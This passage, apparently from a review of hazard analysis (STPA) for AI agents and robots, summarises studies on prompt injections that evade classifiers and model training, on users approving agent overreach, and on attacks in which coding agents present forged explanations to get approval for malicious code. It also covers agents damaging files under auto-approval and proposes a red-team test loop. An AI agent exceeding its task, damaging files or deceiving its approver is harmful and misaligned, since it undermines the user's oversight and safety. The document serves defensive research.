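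The safeguards in the third column cover more hazards but are less dependable. In Choi and colleagues' tests, a classifier detected 326 of 935 ordinary injections and none of the 108 attacks of the new kind. GPT-5.2's own training stopped nearly all the ordinary injections but only about half of the new attacks. A developer should therefore not mark the constraint against threats as enforced just because the model refused every threat in a test.

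### Asking the user

When a rule can't settle a case, the usual solution is to ask the user. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked only 59.6% of the out-of-scope actions.

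Another group began by setting standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They saw fewer prompts than the first group, so the number of prompts alone cannot explain the careless approvals.

The attack-fault tree for the calendar agent is based on the assumption that users wrongly approve 5% of accidental emails. In Yan's study, participants who saw every prompt approved about 40% of the unrequested actions, although nobody was trying to deceive them. The 5% assumption therefore looks optimistic, although the two figures are not directly comparable because some of the unrequested actions were fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight.

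Yan's sessions took about 11 minutes, too short to show whether people become less careful over weeks. Two other papers offer evidence consistent with such a decline, but neither measures how quickly a given user stops reading approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users switch on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust.

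Attackers can also influence what the user sees. In one of Choi and colleagues' attacks, coding agents asked for approval before adding malicious code to a project. The explanation on the screen relied on forged data, so the request looked safe.

Asking users for approval less often may help. For example, when an email contains ten tasks, Kolluri and colleagues' system can ask the user once whether to trust the email instead of asking about each task. They report up to 2.9 times fewer approvals than with an ordinary agent. However, one careless approval would then allow all ten tasks.

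Approvals also need to be specific. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) treats the user's confirmation as one of several checks and limits each authorisation to one exact request. If the agent changes an email's recipient after approval, the email does not go out. This protects the user's decision from later tampering but does not improve the decision itself.

STPA can represent this weakness because it treats the user as a controller and approving a harmful email as an unsafe control action. The analysts then have to ask why the user might approve it. One possible cause is that the user has already approved forty similar requests that day.

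### A supervisor for warehouse robots

Robot designers can also put a separate safeguard around an AI system. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) presents a design from Amazon Robotics for robots that carry goods through warehouses where people work. The STPA behind the design lists three losses, three hazards and nine unsafe control actions. One of the unsafe control actions is that the robot does not slow down when a person is within two metres.

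In the original design, the local safety logic can only let the robot drive normally or make an emergency stop. Negri proposes a runtime safety supervisor between the human operator and the navigation software, with three parts:

- A monitor looks for unfamiliar inputs, declining accuracy, delays and failing sensors.
- A state predictor estimates the risk a short time ahead.
- A decision engine can change the robot's mode, slow it down or stop it.

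The analysis leads to eight safety requirements, each with a threshold and a test. For example, if the monitor detects unfamiliar input, the robot must slow to at most 0.5 metres per second within two seconds. Testers would check this by introducing faults.

In Negri's comparison, the new design meets all eight requirements, but the evidence for this is not yet available. As of March 2026, the analysis and simulation were in progress, and Amazon had not yet scheduled a 30-day pilot with ten robots.

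The supervisor has an advantage over a program that checks emails because it is easier to measure distance and speed than to judge whether a sentence is private. But the analysis covers only accidents. Someone who put up strange patterns in a warehouse might slow down every robot that passed, much as the attackers in the drone wargame used the swarm's fail-safes against it. The supervisor also relies on the robot's sensors, so false readings could cause errors in both the supervisor and the navigation software.

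### From unsafe commands to tests and back

Negri pairs each requirement with a test. A developer of AI agents could do the same with attacks, and then use the results to correct the analysis. Hong and colleagues describe STPA itself as a loop, in which analysts revise the controllers after finding ways they could fail and then repeat the analysis. Adding a red team to that loop would give the following procedure for the calendar agent:

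1. The analysts choose an unsafe control action, such as sending event details to someone with no invitation to the event.
2. The testers turn it into a goal that a program can check, such as the title of a medical appointment arriving at an outside address.
3. The developer enforces the constraint outside the model where possible. Otherwise, the analysts record that the safeguard only makes the loss less likely.
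4. The testers try ordinary requests as well as repeated attacks by someone who knows the rules. They also count the ordinary tasks that the safeguards block, and test the approval step with real people.
5. The analysts use each failure to revise the analysis, and the team repeats the tests. It does so again whenever the developer changes the model, the tools or the rules.

Different failures call for different corrections:

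| Test result | What to revise |
|---|---|
| A forbidden email gets through | The enforcing program or its labels |
| The agent obeys every rule but moves the client meeting for a stranger | The constraints, which need a rule about who may request a change |
| Event details leak through a log that nobody had drawn | The control structure |
| The agent can no longer notify participants | The constraint, or the choice of tools |
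| Users approve malicious emails | The approval step, or the decision to rely on it |

People have tried parts of this procedure. Hong and colleagues revised their hiking chatbot's design on paper after realising that too many notifications might lead operators to stop checking its monitoring screen. Dürrwang and colleagues used a hazard list to plan a real attack on an airbag unit. The Fides paper enforced its policies on running agents and attacked them, but took the attack goals from a benchmark, not from a hazard analysis.

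The complete loop for a language-model agent remains a proposal. Doshi and colleagues' calendar agent would be a practical first test case because it has only three tools, and two of its rules already exist.
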